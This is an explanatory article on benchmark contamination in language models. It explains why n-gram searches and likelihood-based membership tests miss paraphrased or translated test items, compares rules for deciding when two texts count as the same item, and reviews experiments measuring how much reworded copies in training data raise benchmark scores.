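# Why n-gram overlap and likelihood tests miss memorised benchmark items whose wording has changed

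## Benchmarks, training data and the two kinds of memorisation test

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Researchers use the share a model answers correctly to estimate how it would do on new questions of the same kind. Benchmark contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions, in any wording, in a language model's training data, and it tends to make this estimate too high. The two usual checks are to search the training data for runs of words that also occur in the benchmark, and to measure whether the model gives the exact text of a question an unusually high probability. Both depend on exact wording, so they can miss a training text that rewords a question but still raises the score.

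### Training and the probability of a text

A language model works on tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer runs the model over a huge body of text and adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to give the actual next token a higher probability. Meta reportedly pretrained Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024, *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*). Developers usually go through pretraining data only about once (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024, *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*). Fine-tuning is later training on a much smaller collection, often questions paired with good answers, and it may repeat the same example many times.

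The probability that a model gives to a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities. If the first of three tokens gets 0.5, the second gets 0.2 given the first, and the third gets 0.1 given the first two, the text gets 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01. For a text of T tokens:

P(x₁ … x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁ … x_{T−1})

Training on a text raises the probabilities that a model assigns to the text's tokens. A likelihood score is any number computed from these probabilities, and it is meant to distinguish texts that were in the training data from those that were not. Each token's probability depends on the exact tokens before it, so the score can fail to identify a training text that has been reworded.

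### The item and its copies

Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, writes a benchmark item as a pair consisting of the input, which is everything the model receives before it must answer, and the correct answer. For example, GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of arithmetic word problems, has an item about a woman named Janet whose ducks "lay 16 eggs per day". She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, and the model has to work out her daily takings. The correct answer is $18, because she sells 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs.

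This item is useful because Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, printed it beside a paraphrase. In the paraphrase the ducks "produce 16 eggs each day" and Janet "consumes three of them for her morning meal". The numbers are the same, the arithmetic is the same and the answer is still $18. A training text with the original question in it, word for word apart from formatting, is a verbatim copy of the item. A training text with the paraphrase is a reworded copy, and so is one that states the problem in Chinese. (Harder cases exist, such as a problem with the same structure and different numbers, and people disagree about whether those are the same item at all.)

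Contamination covers both kinds of copy. Decontamination tries to undo it, either by removing suspected items from the training data or by leaving them out when computing the score. The standard way to find these items is to search for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens or words. "Janet's ducks lay" is a 3-gram that occurs in the original but not in the paraphrase. Yang and colleagues chose this pair because a search for shared 10-grams does not match them.

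Bordt and colleagues trained models from scratch on web text into which they had inserted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, each a known number of times. They held out 10,000 other questions from the same benchmarks as a control. Their largest model, with 1.6 billion parameters, got 52% of the held-out questions right, compared with 68% of those that had appeared four times in its training data and 95% of those that had appeared 144 times. A reader who saw only the 95% score would have badly overestimated the model.

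Verbatim contamination also happens outside the laboratory. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) examined Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. They found that one of its fine-tuning datasets contained verbatim copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The Olmo team, which reports results on ZebraLogic, had run a decontamination procedure and has since fixed the error.

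### Three claims that come apart

People who say that a model has "memorised" a benchmark may mean that the items were in its training data, that it can reproduce them, or that it scores higher because of them. Treating these claims as equivalent causes much confusion about contamination tests.

A model can be trained on a text and still be unable to reproduce it. In experiments with full control over the training set, *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports cases in which a simple likelihood test identified training texts with a score of 0.97 while the extraction rate, the share of texts that prompting could recover, was zero.

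A model can also complete text verbatim that was not in its training data, at least under the usual definition of being "in" the data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They pretrained a model, collected 50-token passages that it could complete exactly from the first 25 tokens, deleted those passages from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. Some had near-duplicates that the deletion had missed, some survived as shorter fragments, and some were predictable, such as a sequence that counts upwards.

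Memorisation matters most for benchmarks when it raises scores, but it does not always do so. In *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) pretrained BERT, an early language model, on Wikipedia mixed with labelled test examples from classification tasks, then fine-tuned it on the relevant task. They measured memorisation before fine-tuning, as how much more accurately the model filled in labels for examples it had seen than for unseen ones. They measured exploitation after fine-tuning, as the same difference in accuracy on the task itself. In one setting, memorisation was 15 percentage points and exploitation was less than one.

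Bordt and colleagues found that later training can wipe out the advantage. For a model of 124 million parameters, repeating each question twelve times gave an advantage of 18 percentage points with twice the training data that a common rule of thumb recommends (about 20 tokens per parameter). At fifteen times the recommended amount, they could no longer distinguish the advantage from zero, even though the data still contained every question twelve times.

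These are small models, and the sizes of the effects may not carry over to current ones. Regardless of size, finding an item in the training data does not show how many points it added to the score, and an item may have been in the training data even if it cannot be extracted from the model.

### Who can run which test

A corpus-side test searches the training data and does not need the model. The main example is n-gram search. Another is embedding search, which turns each text into a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning and looks for training texts whose numbers are close to those of the test item. A model-side test examines the model's probabilities or outputs, without access to the training data. It may compute a likelihood score, or give the model half of a question and check whether it produces the other half. A few methods need both the model and the training data, such as influence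 functions, which estimate how much each training example affects the model's output on a given test item. Yang and colleagues judge them impractical because of the computation involved.

In practice, which test someone can run depends on what they have access to. Developers have the training corpus, while outsiders usually have only the model, and sometimes only its text output without the probabilities. Developers are therefore best placed to search for contaminated items, but they also publish the scores, so everyone else has to trust them or use a model-side test. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) presents not having to trust the provider as a main attraction of its method, which needs the model's log probabilities. Open models such as Olmo 3 are the exception, since anyone with enough computing power can search their training data.

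Neither kind of test covers all three of the claims above. A corpus search can find the document containing a benchmark item, but it cannot by itself prove that the document affected an answer, as the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) observes. Likelihood tests give evidence about whether a given text was in the training data (membership), but the same survey warns that their calibration can shift between model families and tokenisation methods. Comparing a model's performance on different sets of questions bears most directly on the score, which is what people care about, but the auditor has to rule out that one set was just easier.

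### Counting the errors

A membership test, known in the privacy literature as a membership inference attack, can flag an unseen text as training data (a false positive) or miss a text that was in the training data (a false negative). Most tests produce a score and leave the auditor to choose a threshold. Moving the threshold to lower one error rate raises the other.

Suppose an auditor scores ten texts, and a higher score counts as stronger evidence that a text was in the model's training data. The five texts that were in the training data score 10, 8, 7, 5 and 2. The five unseen texts score 9, 6, 4, 3 and 1. If the auditor flags every text that scores 7 or more, the test catches three of the five training texts, a true positive rate of 60%, and wrongly flags one of the five unseen texts, a false positive rate of 20%. To avoid any false positives, the auditor must raise the threshold to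 10, which lowers the true positive rate to 20%.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", summarises the test's performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. The example has 25 such pairs, and the training text scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUC is 0.68. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

An average over all thresholds mostly reflects thresholds with too many false positives to support an accusation that a model trained on a particular item. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) showed this with an image classifier in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. A simple test based on the model's loss (its error on each example) was right 60% of the time on an even mix of training and unseen images, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images that looked most like training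 data. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it identified no training images. The researchers therefore recommend fixing a low false positive rate in advance and reporting the true positive rate at that rate. Studies of language models have adopted this practice, often with the limit at 1%, as in *ReCaLL* (2024).

Membership tests on pretraining data have performed poorly on either measure. Duan and colleagues tried five of them on the Pythia models, a family with public training data, and almost every AUC was below 0.6. A newer comparison on the same family, *CheckMIABench* (2026), reports no test with an AUC significantly above 0.5 on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) examined whether such poor results were due to weak tests. They used a much stronger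 test, which compares the model under examination with 128 reference models trained on different samples of the data. Under typical training conditions it beat guessing, but the AUC stayed below 0.7 at every model size, and hardly any outside auditor could afford to train the reference models.

All of those results concern texts that appeared in the training data word for word. Memorisation is already hard to detect in such texts, and rewording makes it harder. Rewording also makes false negatives the error to worry about, because a test that finds nothing may have had little chance of finding anything. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) point out that an auditor gets "no evidence" of contamination both when the benchmark is clean and when the test is weak. They also note that a signal too faint to settle any single item can still add up over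 a large benchmark.

### Two ways for the wording to change

There are two quite different situations in which the text a model trained on and the text of the test do not match.

In the first case, somebody rewords the item before training. The training data contains a paraphrase of the ducks problem, and the evaluator later gives the model the official GSM8K question. This is the case that threatens published scores, and it can arise by accident, for instance when a developer trains on synthetic text from another model. In the second case, the model trains on the original item and somebody rewords it at test time. Auditors mostly do this on purpose, and if the score falls, they suspect that the model was relying on the original wording.

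Experiments that train on reworded questions and test on the originals can seem to contradict experiments that do the reverse. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on paraphrased GSM8K test questions, and its score on the originals rose from 28.7% to 95.3%. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models, of at most 344 million parameters, on data containing up to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. At around 100 copies, scores on the original questions rose sharply. When they reworded the questions at test time but kept the numbers the same, scores fell to the level of uncontaminated models, which was practically zero.

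The first experiment shows that a paraphrase in the training data is not necessarily harmless, although the second experiment alone might suggest that memorised answers are tied to the exact wording. The two experiments also differ in model size, in the stage of training and in how much arithmetic the model could do beforehand, so the direction of the rewording cannot be assumed to explain all of the difference in their results.

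Rewording items at test time does not have a consistent effect. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 31 billion parameters, on private facts that each determined which of four options was correct in a programming task. Exposure to the fact raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points on the original tasks and by 3.2 to 10.3 points on paraphrased ones. One likely reason the gain persisted is that the paraphrased task still depended on the same fact and the model only had to pick an option, whereas the models in the MATH experiment had to write out a whole solution.

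Duan and colleagues altered a few tokens in texts from the training data and found that membership tests classed nearly all of the altered versions as unseen. An auditor with the official benchmark faces the opposite case, in which the model trained on an altered version and the auditor holds the original. The tests are unlikely to do much better there, since the token sequences differ either way. However, a real corpus may contain a dozen paraphrases of one question, and an experiment that alters a text after training cannot measure their combined effect.

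## What counts as the same item

Every contamination test needs a rule for deciding when a training text and a test question are the same item. Researchers have used at least four: the two texts must match word for word, share a run of words, mean the same thing, or be similar enough that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. A pasted copy of the ducks problem counts as the same item under all four rules, but the harder pairs below, most of which appeared in real datasets, count under some and not others. The choice of rule can more than triple the number of training texts counted as contaminated.

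### Exact match

Under the strictest rule, an item is in the training data only if some training text contains it token for token. Few people apply this rule. Spiesberger and colleagues, for instance, ignore differences in formatting. This is reasonable because, as Liu and colleagues point out, changing the capitals in a sentence can completely change its sequence of tokens without changing its meaning.

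*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) defines this kind of allowance formally. A text of ℓ tokens is a member of the training data at tolerance ε if some run of ℓ tokens in that data lies within distance ε of it. Setting ε = 0 gives exact match. Under this definition, a text with a near-copy in the training data can no longer serve as an "unseen" control in experiments. The tolerance handles typing errors and stray punctuation, but it does little for the ducks paraphrase, where nearly every clause has changed, because a tolerance wide enough to admit the paraphrase would probably admit many unrelated texts too.

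An advantage of exact matching is that a hit leaves little doubt that two items are the same. For example, Spiesberger and colleagues found ZebraLogic puzzles verbatim in Olmo 3's training data.

### Sharing a run of words

Liu and colleagues define a text as a member of a dataset if it shares at least one n-gram with any text in the dataset. If n is the length of the whole text, the rule requires an exact match, and smaller values allow looser matches. Most approximate definitions require many matching n-grams rather than one. Liu and colleagues chose this definition because it errs towards calling texts members, so a text that still counts as a non-member is a strong example of one.

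The two versions of the ducks problem share runs of at most four words, such as "muffins for her friends". The rule therefore counts the paraphrase as the same item only if n is 4 or less.

Yang and colleagues give two abstract algebra questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, as an example of a false match. Each question gives two statements and asks which are true. In the first question, one statement is that every group of order p², with p prime, is Abelian, and the other concerns Sylow subgroups. In the second, the statements are that every group of order 42 has a normal subgroup of order 7, and that every such group has one of order 8. The answers differ, since both statements are true in the first question and only one is true in the second. But the questions share the same four options, from "A. True, True" to "D. False, True", which form a run of twelve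 words. An n-gram test can therefore tell the questions apart only if n is at least 13.

So no value of n handles both pairs correctly. Leaving the options out of the comparison does not help, because at n = 4 the algebra questions still match on "Every group of order".

Ordinary text has the same problem on a larger scale. Duan and colleagues took passages from the held-out part of the Pile, the public dataset used to train the Pythia models, after a further round of removing duplicates of training documents. For each passage, they computed the share of its 7-word runs that occurred anywhere in the training data. The mean was 32.5% for Wikipedia, around 40% for two collections of scientific papers and 76.9% for GitHub code. At the Wikipedia average, about 63 of the 194 runs in a 200-word passage would also be in the training data, and one is enough to count the passage as a member at n =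 7.

Duplicates left after cleaning cannot fully explain the overlap. Duan and colleagues also tested Wikipedia articles created from August 2023 onwards, more than three years after the date of the Wikipedia copy in the Pile. On average, those articles still shared 13.9% of their 7-word runs with the training data. People reuse stock phrases, quotations and boilerplate, and programmers reuse even more. A larger n would lower these figures but miss more altered copies.

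### What remains after deleting a text

A rule can also produce the opposite error by classing a text as absent when the training data still holds most of what a model needs to reproduce it. In a retraining experiment by Liu and colleagues, for example, new models could still complete passages that had been deleted from their training data.

They ran it on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text at four model sizes, from about 0.3 to 2.8 billion parameters. The smallest model could complete 76,648 of the 50-token passages and the largest 175,813. The researchers then deleted the passages each model could complete and retrained at the same size.

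They repeated the removal at four levels of strictness. The exact filter deleted only stretches identical to a full 50-token passage. The three stricter filters deleted any 50-token stretch that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with one of the passages.

| Filter | Training tokens kept | Passages the new model still completed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact (n = 50) | 99.95% | 40–48% |
| n = 20 | 99.4% | 8–10% |
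| n = 10 | 98.4% | 2.5–4% |
| n = 5 | 69% | 1–1.8% |

Three of the four models completed about 40% of the passages after exact filtering, and the smallest completed 48%. The 5-gram filter reduced this to between 1% and 1.8% across the four model sizes, but it also removed nearly a third of the training data, which few developers would accept.

To find out how a model could still complete passages after their removal, the researchers searched the original training data for close neighbours of a random sample of these passages, because searching for all of them would have taken too much computation. They found near-duplicates for every passage they checked. The exact filter had removed one passage quoting the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, but other copies remained, including one without the comma after "In all criminal prosecutions". In other cases, the data contained shorter overlaps.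 Many web pages come from templates with only the topic changed, such as "A selection of articles related to" followed by a subject, so a model can learn the template from one page and complete another.

The rest was predictable text. The passages left after the 5-gram filter included the ten times table, lists of the letters of the alphabet and repetitive headings. Liu and colleagues gave these passages to a GPT-2 model trained on different data. The stricter the filter, the larger the share of remaining passages that this model could also complete, which suggests that those passages could be completed without memorising them.

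Liu and colleagues found no surviving passage that required more than copying neighbours or continuing a pattern. The 40% figure is therefore mainly evidence against exact match as a definition, since most people would say that a training set with the Sixth Amendment minus one comma contains the Sixth Amendment. They also show that someone can game the n-gram definition by building training data that shares no n-gram with a chosen text but still teaches a model to complete it.

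### Sameness of meaning

A third rule treats two texts as the same item if they ask the same thing, whatever the wording or language. The ducks paraphrase clearly counts as the same item under this rule, and a Chinese translation would too. For programming benchmarks, Yang and colleagues extend the rule to a solution rewritten from Python into C or Java.

Yang and colleagues found an example in the MATH benchmark, where one test question is "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" and one official training question is "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?" Both answers are 81, but the longest run of words the questions share is "How many". The researchers found 79 such cases between MATH's training and test questions, equal to 1.6% of the test set. A developer who used only the training questions, as the benchmark intends, would still train on reworded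 test items.

Finding reworded benchmark items requires deciding when two texts mean the same thing. *DCR* (2025), a method for quantifying contamination, counts a training text once its similarity score against the benchmark item passes a threshold. Its definition covers content that is "semantically equivalent or closely related", and "closely related" lets in texts that make different claims. In the paper's example, the benchmark contains the statement that Donald Trump is the 47th US president, and the training data contains the statement that Kamala Harris lost the 2024 election. To get from the second to the first, a reader has to know who the other main candidate was and how many presidents there had been. If that pair counts, so does much of the news coverage of the election, and no model trained on the news could take an uncontaminated test on current affairs.

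In other cases the rule looks too narrow. Yang and colleagues print two problems from GSM8K, one from the test set and one that a model may train on. In the test problem, Emil is 19, and when he turns 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. In the training problem, Diane is 16, and when she turns 30 she will be half of Alex's age and twice Allison's. Both ask for the sum of the other two people's ages now. For Emil the answer is 50 and for Diane it is 47, so the two problems do not mean the same. But a single formula solves both. If the person is a years old now and will be b at the later date, the others will then be 2b and b/2, and b − a years have to come off each:

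2b + b/2 − 2(b − a) = 2a + b/2

A model that has learned this pattern from the Diane example can answer the question about Emil without any new reasoning. Yang and colleagues suspect that training on such cases mostly teaches memorised solutions, but they leave open whether it counts as contamination.

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, propose to decide whether training text counts as the same item by asking whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. A paraphrase or translation of an item exists only because somebody had the item, so it counts as the item itself. A new problem on a familiar template would have been in the training data anyway, so they class it separately as "distributional" contamination, which they regard as a threat to what the score measures.

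This works well when the history of a text is known, but the history of the question about multiples of 11 is not. Two people could easily have written such a natural question independently, in which case keeping the test set private would have prevented nothing. The model gets the same help whether the question was copied or written independently. A rule about origins is useful for deciding who should have been more careful, but the inflation of a score depends on what the training text contains.

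### Learning one is enough to solve the other

Spiesberger and colleagues call a training item a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. This definition covers paraphrases, translations, and training problems that are more general than the test problem.

One of their examples involves MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks. The test task is to find, for a string of 0s and 1s, the largest amount by which the 0s outnumber the 1s in any unbroken stretch. The training data contains a different exercise, which asks for the largest sum of any unbroken stretch of a list of whole numbers. On the surface, the two have little in common. But if every 0 becomes +1 and every 1 becomes −1, the sum of a stretch is exactly the number of 0s minus the number of 1s, and the solution to the training exercise solves the test task. (The fit is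 not quite perfect. For a string made up entirely of 1s, the benchmark's solution returns 0 and the general one returns −1.)

The relation holds in only one direction. A training problem that is harder or more general than the test problem counts as a duplicate of it, but one that solves only part of the test problem does not. The other definitions are symmetric; for example, if one text is a paraphrase of another, the reverse is also true.

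The functional definition covers far more pairs than sameness of meaning does. Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model classify 2,350 of the duplicate pairs they had found by type of duplication. Near-verbatim restatements, paraphrases and translations (into another human or programming language) made up about 27% of the pairs for CodeForces, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, and about 30% for MBPP. Pairs with different problem statements but the same underlying algorithm made up 63% for CodeForces and 43% for MBPP. Pairs in which the training problem was more general than the benchmark item made up another 8% for CodeForces and 23% for MBPP. Requiring sameness of meaning would exclude around 70% of the pairs. The share of benchmark items with at least one duplicate would fall by less, because one item can have several duplicates of different kinds.

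An obvious objection is that the definition sets no clear limit on what counts as the same item. The same formula solves every quadratic equation, but a student who has practised on other quadratics hasn't cheated. Spiesberger and colleagues try to set a limit in their instructions to the language model that judges the pairs. Under these instructions, two competitive programming problems do not match merely because both use a common technique such as dynamic programming. But the instructions do allow a match when the training problem supplies the key insight for the test problem. This is a weaker requirement than being enough to solve it, so the rule they apply is somewhat wider than their stated definition.

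Whether two items count as the same also depends on the learner. A person who understands the list exercise can solve the one about 0s and 1s, but a model may learn to answer the first correctly without being able to solve the second. Whether a given duplicate helps a given model therefore has to be measured, and in the experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues the gain varied a great deal between benchmarks.

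Factual questions cause a different problem. One question in MMLU is which meat goes into a traditional Reuben sandwich. Yang and colleagues found a match in FLAN, a collection of fine-tuning data, where a short description of the sandwich precedes practically the same question. They count this as a reworded copy, as would any rule based on meaning. Under a strict reading of the functional definition, though, the description alone would count as contamination, and so would any recipe that mentions corned beef. That is hard to accept for a benchmark meant to measure general knowledge, since people and models acquire such knowledge by reading. Angulo and colleagues add the necessary qualification that earlier access to information is contamination only if it lets the model reach the score by some means other than the ability the score is supposed to measure.

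The table compares the main pairs. Run lengths are counted in words from the questions as printed, including any answer options but ignoring capitals and punctuation.

| Pair | Longest shared run of words | Same meaning? | Is learning one enough for the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janet's ducks and the paraphrase | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Three-digit multiples of 11 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Emil's and Diane's families | 8 | No | Yes, if the model learns the method |
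| Largest sum of a stretch, and 0s minus 1s | 3 | No | Yes, from the general problem to the specific one |
| Two algebra questions with the same options | 12 | No | No |

Exact match rejects all five pairs. N-gram membership does worse because the only pair of unrelated problems, the algebra questions, has the longest run in common. For n from 9 to 12, it links only that pair.

### Choosing a definition for a purpose

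Liu and colleagues said in a conference talk that the definition "should match the downstream consequences we care about". Those consequences differ for copyright, privacy and benchmark scores, so there is little reason to expect one definition to serve all three.

Copyright protects a work's wording but not its facts or methods, so a definition for copyright purposes should be based on wording. It should tolerate small changes, for the reason the Sixth Amendment example illustrates. A definition based on meaning would be far too broad, because it would count a news report and a rival paper's account of the same event as one text. A rights holder may also care about what the model can output, but the retraining experiment shows that this is a separate matter. A developer could in good faith delete every exact copy of a passage, retrain from scratch and still have a model that recites it.

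Privacy depends on whether the training data contained the sensitive information in some form, and hardly at all on the wording. Duan and colleagues give the example of a company's plan to launch a product in the second quarter of 2025. A competitor learns the same thing from any paraphrase of the plan. They suggest a membership test based on closeness of meaning. They also note that differential privacy, a formal guarantee that limits how much any single training record can affect a model, does not immediately cover paraphrases, because a paraphrase is not literally one of the records.

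For a score to be valid, items with the same meaning must at least count as the same item, since training on a reworded copy can raise a model's score substantially. Whether the definition should be broader depends on what the score is meant to show. If a developer presents a GSM8K result as evidence that a model can reason through unfamiliar kinds of problems, the Diane problem counts as a leak and the functional definition is appropriate. If the developer claims only that the model can do familiar types of school arithmetic, training on the Diane problem is legitimate practice, much like a pupil working through past papers.

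Published contamination figures mean little without the rule used to decide what counts as the same item. Spiesberger and colleagues found that Olmo 3's training data contained at least one semantic duplicate of every MBPP problem in their test set, although the model's developers had already run that data through an n-gram filter.

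## What a model gains from a reworded copy

Reworded copies in the training data matter for a benchmark only if they change the score. Researchers have tested this by training models on altered versions of test items and then evaluating them on the official items. The gains ranged from none to more than 70 percentage points, and some scores fell.

### Paraphrased test sets

Yang and colleagues had a language model rewrite whole test sets. The model rewrote a question again if a contamination check, such as an n-gram search, could still match it to the original. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 on the rewritten versions of MMLU and GSM8K. For HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions to complete, they fine-tuned CodeLlama, a version of Llama 2 for programming, on rewrites that changed the coding style, names and implementation. The table gives the percentage scores of the 13-billion-parameter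 models on the original items.

| Training text | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 54.8 | 28.7 | 36.0 |
| Verbatim test set | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Paraphrased test set | 85.9 | 95.3 | 81.1 |
| Test set translated into Chinese (MMLU) or C (HumanEval) | 80.9 | – | 48.2 |

Training on paraphrases produced 93% of the gain from training on verbatim copies on GSM8K, and about 70% of that gain on MMLU and HumanEval. GPT-4, a far larger model, scored 67.0% on HumanEval. The smaller, 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model improved even more on GSM8K, from 14.6% to 86.7%.

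The 85.9% on MMLU comes from rewriting both the question and its four options. When Yang and colleagues rewrote only the question, the score was 89.9%. The model can probably recognise the item from the unchanged options.

Training on paraphrases can raise a score greatly, but these numbers are a poor guide to what happens in practice, because the models trained on paraphrases of the entire test set, and the MMLU models went through them 16 times. On MMLU and GSM8K, the original models also saw five example questions with answers before each test question, while the fine-tuned models saw none. This difference probably favoured the original models, so it does not explain the gain.

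More seriously, the experiment has no comparison model fine-tuned on other questions of the same kind. Some of the rise on GSM8K may come from practice with school arithmetic, and the experiment cannot measure how much.

### Translated test sets

A Chinese translation shares almost no tokens with the English question, but it helped the 13-billion-parameter model nearly as much as an English paraphrase did (80.9% against 85.9%). C translations of HumanEval's Python solutions helped much less.

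In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained two multilingual models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen1.5 7B, on translated test sets from three multiple-choice benchmarks. They used seven languages: Chinese, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. For each combination of model, benchmark and language, they trained a separate copy of the model for 36 passes over the translated test set and then tested it on the English original.

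On MMLU, all 14 scores rose, by between 1.4 and 17.4 percentage points. On MathQA, a benchmark of mathematical word problems, they rose by 38 to 53 points. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, half of the scores fell. Llama 3 dropped from 60.8% to 46.2% after training on the Korean version but rose to 79.9% after training on the Italian one.

Yao and colleagues suspect bad translations, which is plausible because they translated with Llama 3 8B. They also suggest that models memorise facts and arithmetic more easily than reasoning in words, but the 19-point gain from Italian doesn't fit that explanation well.

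Gains from European languages generally transferred to English more than gains from Asian ones did. Yao and colleagues think this is because European languages share more word fragments with English, or perhaps organise concepts more similarly. A large exception was Qwen1.5, whose best ARC-Challenge result came from Chinese.

### Items the model did not train on

In both experiments, the models trained on altered versions of the items they were later tested on. Spiesberger and colleagues added two comparisons. They split each benchmark into halves, trained on duplicates of one half (the "seen" items), and tested on the original items of both. They also tested the models on a control benchmark from a related area. If the duplicates merely leak answers, only the seen half should improve. If the model has improved at the general skill, the control should improve as well. Spiesberger and colleagues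 call it "shallow generalization" when the unseen half improves but the control does not.

The researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B Instruct on three benchmarks, using step-by-step solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. The MBPP duplicates were paraphrased tasks with alternative Python solutions. For ZebraLogic, they paraphrased the puzzles, shuffled the clues or substituted categories, such as shapes for colours.

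The third benchmark was MuSR, and the study used 250 of its murder mysteries. Each mystery is a long story generated from a tree of facts about two suspects, and the model has to name the murderer. The closest duplicates were new stories based on the same tree, while the most distant ones also replaced all the facts about the innocent suspect.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The controls were TrueDetective (detective puzzles) for MuSR, HumanEval for MBPP and ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic.

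| Benchmark | Training items | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Verbatim copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Semantic duplicates (three kinds) | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| | Similar texts that are not duplicates | – | 65.3–68.6 | 25.1–26.7 |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Verbatim copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
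| | Similar texts that are not duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Verbatim copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| | Shuffled, substituted and paraphrased | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| | Similar texts that are not duplicates | – | 22.9 | – |

Training on verbatim copies or on any of the three kinds of duplicate raised the MuSR score by about 20 points, and the unseen half rose as much as the seen half. On MBPP, verbatim copies helped mostly with the seen items, while the gains from semantic duplicates were smaller and nearly equal across the halves (8.7 and 7.2 points). Each MBPP score has a standard error of more than three points, so these smaller gains are less than two standard errors of the difference if the scores are treated as independent.

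ZebraLogic is the clearest counterexample. Paraphrasing the puzzles barely changed the score, and neither did combining shuffled clues with either paraphrasing or changed categories. Applying all three changes lowered the score by more than eight points on both halves. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the differences add up until the training material is too unlike the real test, since changing the categories also changes the worked solutions.

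The rows for similar texts show whether any training on related material would help. The researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the texts in its own corpus that an embedding search found closest to the benchmark items, leaving out duplicates. The MuSR and MBPP scores barely changed, and the ZebraLogic score fell by 14 points.

This comparison is good evidence that topically similar text gives no general benefit on MBPP, because the corpus is full of short Python exercises. The evidence is weaker for MuSR. Even the closest texts had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 (1 means the same direction in the embedding space), and a manual check found no MuSR-like problems among them. Other murder mysteries in the same format might therefore have helped as much as the duplicates.

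### A realistic dose

Fine-tuning only on duplicates gives them far more weight than they would have in a normal training set, so Spiesberger and colleagues also estimated how often duplicates occur naturally. They took the 0.1% of training texts closest to each MBPP problem and checked a sample of them for semantic duplicates. About 40% were duplicates, which implies about 4 duplicates of a given problem per 10,000 training texts.

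They then mixed MuSR items into ordinary fine-tuning data at that rate. The "clean" training set had 10,000 examples and no MuSR items. For the second set, they replaced 500 of those examples with semantic duplicates, four for each of the 125 seen items. The third set had four verbatim copies of each seen item instead. They trained Olmo 3 7B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B on each set for ten passes, starting from versions that had only been pretrained.

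The table shows accuracy in percent after the tenth pass. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large between the clean and semantic-duplicate runs if the duplicates had no effect.

| Model | Half | Before | Clean | Semantic duplicates | Verbatim copies | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Seen | 49.9 | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 | 0.001 |
| | Unseen | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 | 0.037 |
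| Qwen3 | Seen | 55.4 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 | <0.001 |
| | Unseen | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 | <0.001 |
| Qwen3.5 | Seen | 55.5 | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 | <0.001 |
| | Unseen | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 | 0.009 |

Training on semantic duplicates of half of the benchmark raised accuracy on the other half by 10 to 11 points over the clean run in all three models. The two Qwen models got almost all the seen items right after training on verbatim copies, far more than after training on semantic duplicates, but did not do significantly better on the unseen items.

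The Olmo 3 result is the least convincing. After five passes, its clean and contaminated runs were indistinguishable on the unseen items (p = 0.85), and part of the later gap arose because the clean model dropped from 57.4% to 51.0%. The p-values come from comparing two trained models question by question, so they don't account for chance variation between training runs, which could matter when a score can move by six points in five passes. The Qwen results are more convincing because both Qwen models already had a significant gain on the unseen items after five passes.

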